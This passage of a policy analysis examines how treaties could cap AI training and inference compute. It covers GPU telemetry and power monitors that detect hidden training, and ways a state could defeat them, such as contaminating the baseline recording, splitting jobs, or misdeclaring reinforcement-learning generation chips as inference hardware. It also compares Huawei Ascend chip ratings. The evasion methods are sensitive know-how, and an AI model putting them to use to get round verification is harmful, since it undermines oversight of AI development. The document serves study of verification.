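An outside probe needs access to every monitored machine, but Nvidia's chips already report power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine such readings, taken once a second, to identify training. In 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, its classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and misclassified other work as training in 3.06 percent of cases. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent against the disguises that were hardest to detect. The readings pass through software that the owner controls,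 so a state could falsify them unless the hardware prevented it.

A monitor can be trained to recognize permitted work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 55,556 chips would raise about 6,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large hidden training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once.

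This monitor depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training, a minute and a half, to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold. In a test that ran training alongside inference, the monitor then missed all of the training and raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. A state that knew when inspectors were recording could therefore prevent the monitor from detecting such training by running a little training during the recording.

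A large training run lasts for weeks, so a detector has many chances to catch one that is disguised. If the detector has a 48 percent chance of catching the disguise in each time window, and the windows are independent, it will miss ten in a row only 0.14 percent of the time. The windows are unlikely to be independent, though, because a disguise that evades the detector once will probably keep evading it.

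None of the three studies tested an Ascend chip. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on one type of data-center GPU usually worked on another, with accuracy above 90 percent. But classifiers trained on consumer cards often fell below 50 percent on data-center chips. Ascend chips have a different architecture and software, so inspectors would need new recordings, probably with Huawei's help.

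Other outside signs are weaker. Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls size an unreliable test in agreements between states, because a state is in effect a single customer and can split a large job into smaller ones. Traffic inside a server doesn't help much either, since both training and inference spread models across chips. The paper suggests letting data flow only from the chips that hold a model's early layers to those that hold its later ones. This would allow inference but block the backward pass, which training requires. The restriction would probably need custom network equipment, and nobody knows how easily an owner could get around it.

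Future chips could also keep signed records of their work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between records of how much computation a chip did, what kind of work it was, and details such as the training data. A limit on the operations in a training run requires a record of the amount of computation, and declared-use caps also require a record of the kind of work. Huawei would have to build this record-keeping into its chips, and the United States would have to trust it.

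### Reinforcement learning belongs to both classes

Each round of reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The inference step is decode, in which the model generates answers to a batch of tasks. An optimizer then updates the weights based on the answers' scores, and the updated model generates the next batch of answers.

Published measurements put generation at between about half and over 90 percent of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors from Huawei, cites shares of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent from earlier work. Its own tests gave 49 percent with fairly short answers and 58 percent with long reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50 percent for a small model. Longer answers raise the share. For answers of up to 16,000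 tokens, *SortedRL* (2026) says generation can take 70 percent of computing resources, and *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84 percent of the time for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model. *RollPacker* (2025) found 71 percent for a task in which another model judged the answers.

The last column of the table uses the illustrative ratios of 0.90 for generation and 0.45 for everything else, with each share taken as a share of H100 time.

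| Source | Workload | Time spent on generation | 910C rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Fairly short answers | 49% | 0.60 |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% | 0.63 |
| *SortedRL* | Up to 16,000 tokens | 70% | 0.69 |
| *RollPacker* | Another model judges the answers | 71% | 0.70 |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 0.78 |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 0.83 |
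| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | over 0.86 |

For reinforcement learning, a training rating of 0.45 would therefore be too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. The true factor is probably a little smaller, because some chips are idle for part of the generation time. In the usual setup, the weights can't change until the longest answer is finished, so chips that finish early have to wait.

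The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it is reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining takes four fifths of the H100 time, reinforcement learning takes one fifth, and generation takes 85 percent of the reinforcement learning time. The 910C's rating for the project is 0.49, barely above 0.45. If reinforcement learning takes half the H100 time instead, the rating is 0.57.

Declared-use caps have a worse problem, because a training job can run generation and weight updates on separate chips. According to *ReFlow* (2026), developers increasingly do this, running the two in parallel. The generating chips never perform an optimizer update, which is the clearest sign of training in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, so a power monitor would probably classify them as inference chips. Suppose a job needs 50,000 H100s and spends 85 percent of its time on generation. If the owner declares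 the generating chips as inference hardware, only 7,500 count against the training cap.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, so this declaration would be false. To prove it, inspectors would have to know what the answers are for. One clue is that the generating chips regularly need new weights, whereas a public service changes its model much less often. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the weights come to about 671 GB in an 8-bit format. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's network traffic for later checks, which could reveal such transfers if the two groups of chips are in different clusters. The paper doesn't address chips hidden from inspectors, which would defeat all four designs.

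An owner can also delay training on its inference chips' output. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning as a second record of what it learned, alongside the weights. A state could store synthetic data of this kind and train another model on it months later. While the chips were generating the data, inspectors would see only decode, with no regular weight transfers.

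More computation during inference can make a model more capable without further training. Gholipour and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 improved when it received more computation while answering, as well as during training. A state with a strict training cap but a loose inference cap could therefore still apply far more reasoning to each problem than its rival could.

### Fleets with both kinds of chip

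A state that owns both H100s and 910Cs can train on the H100s and run inference on the 910Cs. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, needs half of them to serve its users, and trains on the rest. If it then buys 55,556 Ascend 910C packages to take over all the inference, its training capacity rises from 50,000 H100s to 100,000 and its users notice no difference.

A negotiator who mainly wants to limit training might have rated each 910C at its training ratio of 0.45. The new packages would then count as 25,000 H100s, but they added 50,000 H100s of training capacity by running only inference, because each one freed 0.90 of an H100 for training. A 910C is therefore worth 0.90 even for training, as long as its owner still has H100s running inference. Once all the H100s are training, a further package can only train at 0.45 or add more inference. A rating based on the 910C's own training speed can't account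 for this, because the package's worth depends on which other chips its owner has.

The best-workload cap correctly counts this fleet as 150,000 H100s, the sum of the 100,000 of training and 50,000 of inference that the fleet delivers. Accurate declarations would work too, because the H100s would count against the training cap once they stopped serving users.

China's leading developers generally divide work this way, as DeepSeek does, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Any H100s or H800s these chips replace would become available for training.

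Training and inference are harder to separate within reinforcement learning. Gholipour and colleagues warn that the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights can assign different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates. This happens even with identical weights, because number formats and low-level code differ. Generating answers in INT8 on 910Cs and updating the weights in FP8 on Nvidia chips would probably make the mismatch worse, so a mixed fleet may help less with reinforcement learning than with serving users.

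### Huawei's 950PR and 950DT

Huawei now sells different chips for different workloads, but it doesn't divide them into training and inference. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) recommended the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Both support FP8 and have 2 TB/s of link bandwidth, but they differ in memory. The table compares them with the H100 and the planned 960 series.

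| Chip | FP8 peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic relative to H100 | Bandwidth relative to H100 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1 PFLOP/s | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.51 | 0.48 | Volume production since early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOP/s | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.51 | 1.19 | In service by November 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 PFLOP/s | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1.01 | 2.87 | Planned for early 2027 |
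| Ascend 960PR | 2 PFLOP/s | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 1.01 | 0.72 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |

On paper, the 950PR has about half the arithmetic performance and half the memory bandwidth of an H100, so a single ratio of 0.5 would suit it well. The 950DT's bandwidth ratio is 2.4 times its arithmetic ratio, a wider gap than the one between the illustrative 910C ratios. A rule based only on arithmetic would give the two versions the same rating, even though the 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth.

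Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the 950 series largely because fast memory is scarce. The 950PR probably uses a slower, more plentiful type, leaving the fast memory for the 950DT. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT. At those volumes, the 950DT would account for 30 percent of the two versions' combined arithmetic but 52 percent of their memory bandwidth.

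The 950DT's first known uses are in inference. IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用* reports that a cluster in the southern city of Shantou began using it on November 13, 2026, to generate model output for sale to customers abroad. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei scheduled a cloud service based on the 950 series for September 30 in China, and its *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service opened to customers abroad on November 30. For training, Huawei said in September only that tests had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to start in 2027.

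Huawei's projections suggest that the gap between training and inference will grow. In the 2025 speech, Xu said that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as the 384-package 910C system and run inference 26.5 times as fast. The larger system has 21.3 times as many accelerators, so each 950DT would train about 0.80 times as fast as a 910C package and run inference about 1.24 times as fast. Multiplying the illustrative ratios by these figures gives 0.36 for training and 1.12 for inference. The comparison is rough because the inference projection assumes a 4-bit format that the 910C lacks, and very large systems usually lose some speed per chip.

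Nvidia has also planned a specialized chip, the Rubin CPX. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investment newsletter Convequity, describes it as a prefill chip with cheaper graphics memory, due in late 2026. If both companies sell chips for single phases of inference, a rating for inference as a whole will become less meaningful for both.

### Are two classes enough?

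Two classes, training and inference, are enough for the 910C on current evidence, because its prefill and decode ratios in Huawei's tests were both about 0.9. They may also be enough for the 950DT as it performs today. In DeepSeek's figures, it reached 33 percent of a Blackwell chip's throughput in prefill and 42 percent in decode, so a single inference rating could be within 13 percent of both.

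The specifications suggest that this may not last. If software brings the 950DT close to its hardware limits, its prefill ratio will be nearer to its training ratio than to its decode ratio. It would then be more useful to separate work that depends on arithmetic (pretraining and prefill) from work that depends on memory bandwidth (decode, including the generation of answers in reinforcement learning). Component limits already do this, and they don't require inspectors to know what the work is for.

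However, Xu argues that training needs high memory and link bandwidth as well as fast arithmetic, which is why Huawei recommends the 950DT rather than the cheaper 950PR for training. A limit on arithmetic alone would miss the 950DT's bandwidth advantage.

Inspectors could probably check a third class as easily as two. When Kimpson's monitor was trained only on decode, it flagged every window of prefill as unfamiliar. But each additional class would require negotiating another cap and measuring another ratio for every chip.

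### The case for keeping one ratio

The best argument for a single ratio is that inspectors only have to count chips. Declared-use caps need a monitor on every chip, or on a large random sample. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's architecture and weights. A probe that can detect training might also reveal the secrets a developer most wants to protect.

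A single ratio also gives the parties less to argue about. Every measured ratio depends on choices they could dispute, such as which AI model and software version to use in the test. Separate ratings would double the number of these disputes for every chip, and Huawei plans a new generation each year, sometimes in two versions.

A wrong ratio may also cause a smaller error than failed verification. In the illustrative case, the best single ratio is off by a factor of 1.41 for both training and inference. Declared-use caps have no such error if everyone complies, but a state that secretly trains on all its chips reaches 1.5 times its training limit with 910Cs and twice its limit with H100s. If it has to disguise the training with methods like those in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it reaches 1.15 to 1.36 times its limit with 910Cs and 1.31 to 1.72 times with H100s. For H100s, most of that range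 is above 1.41 or close to it, so declared-use caps are clearly better only if inspectors catch most disguised training.

This argument weakens as chips become more specialized. The planned Ascend 960DT has about the same arithmetic throughput as an H100 but 2.87 times its memory bandwidth. If its speed followed those specifications, even the best single ratio would be wrong by a factor of 1.68.
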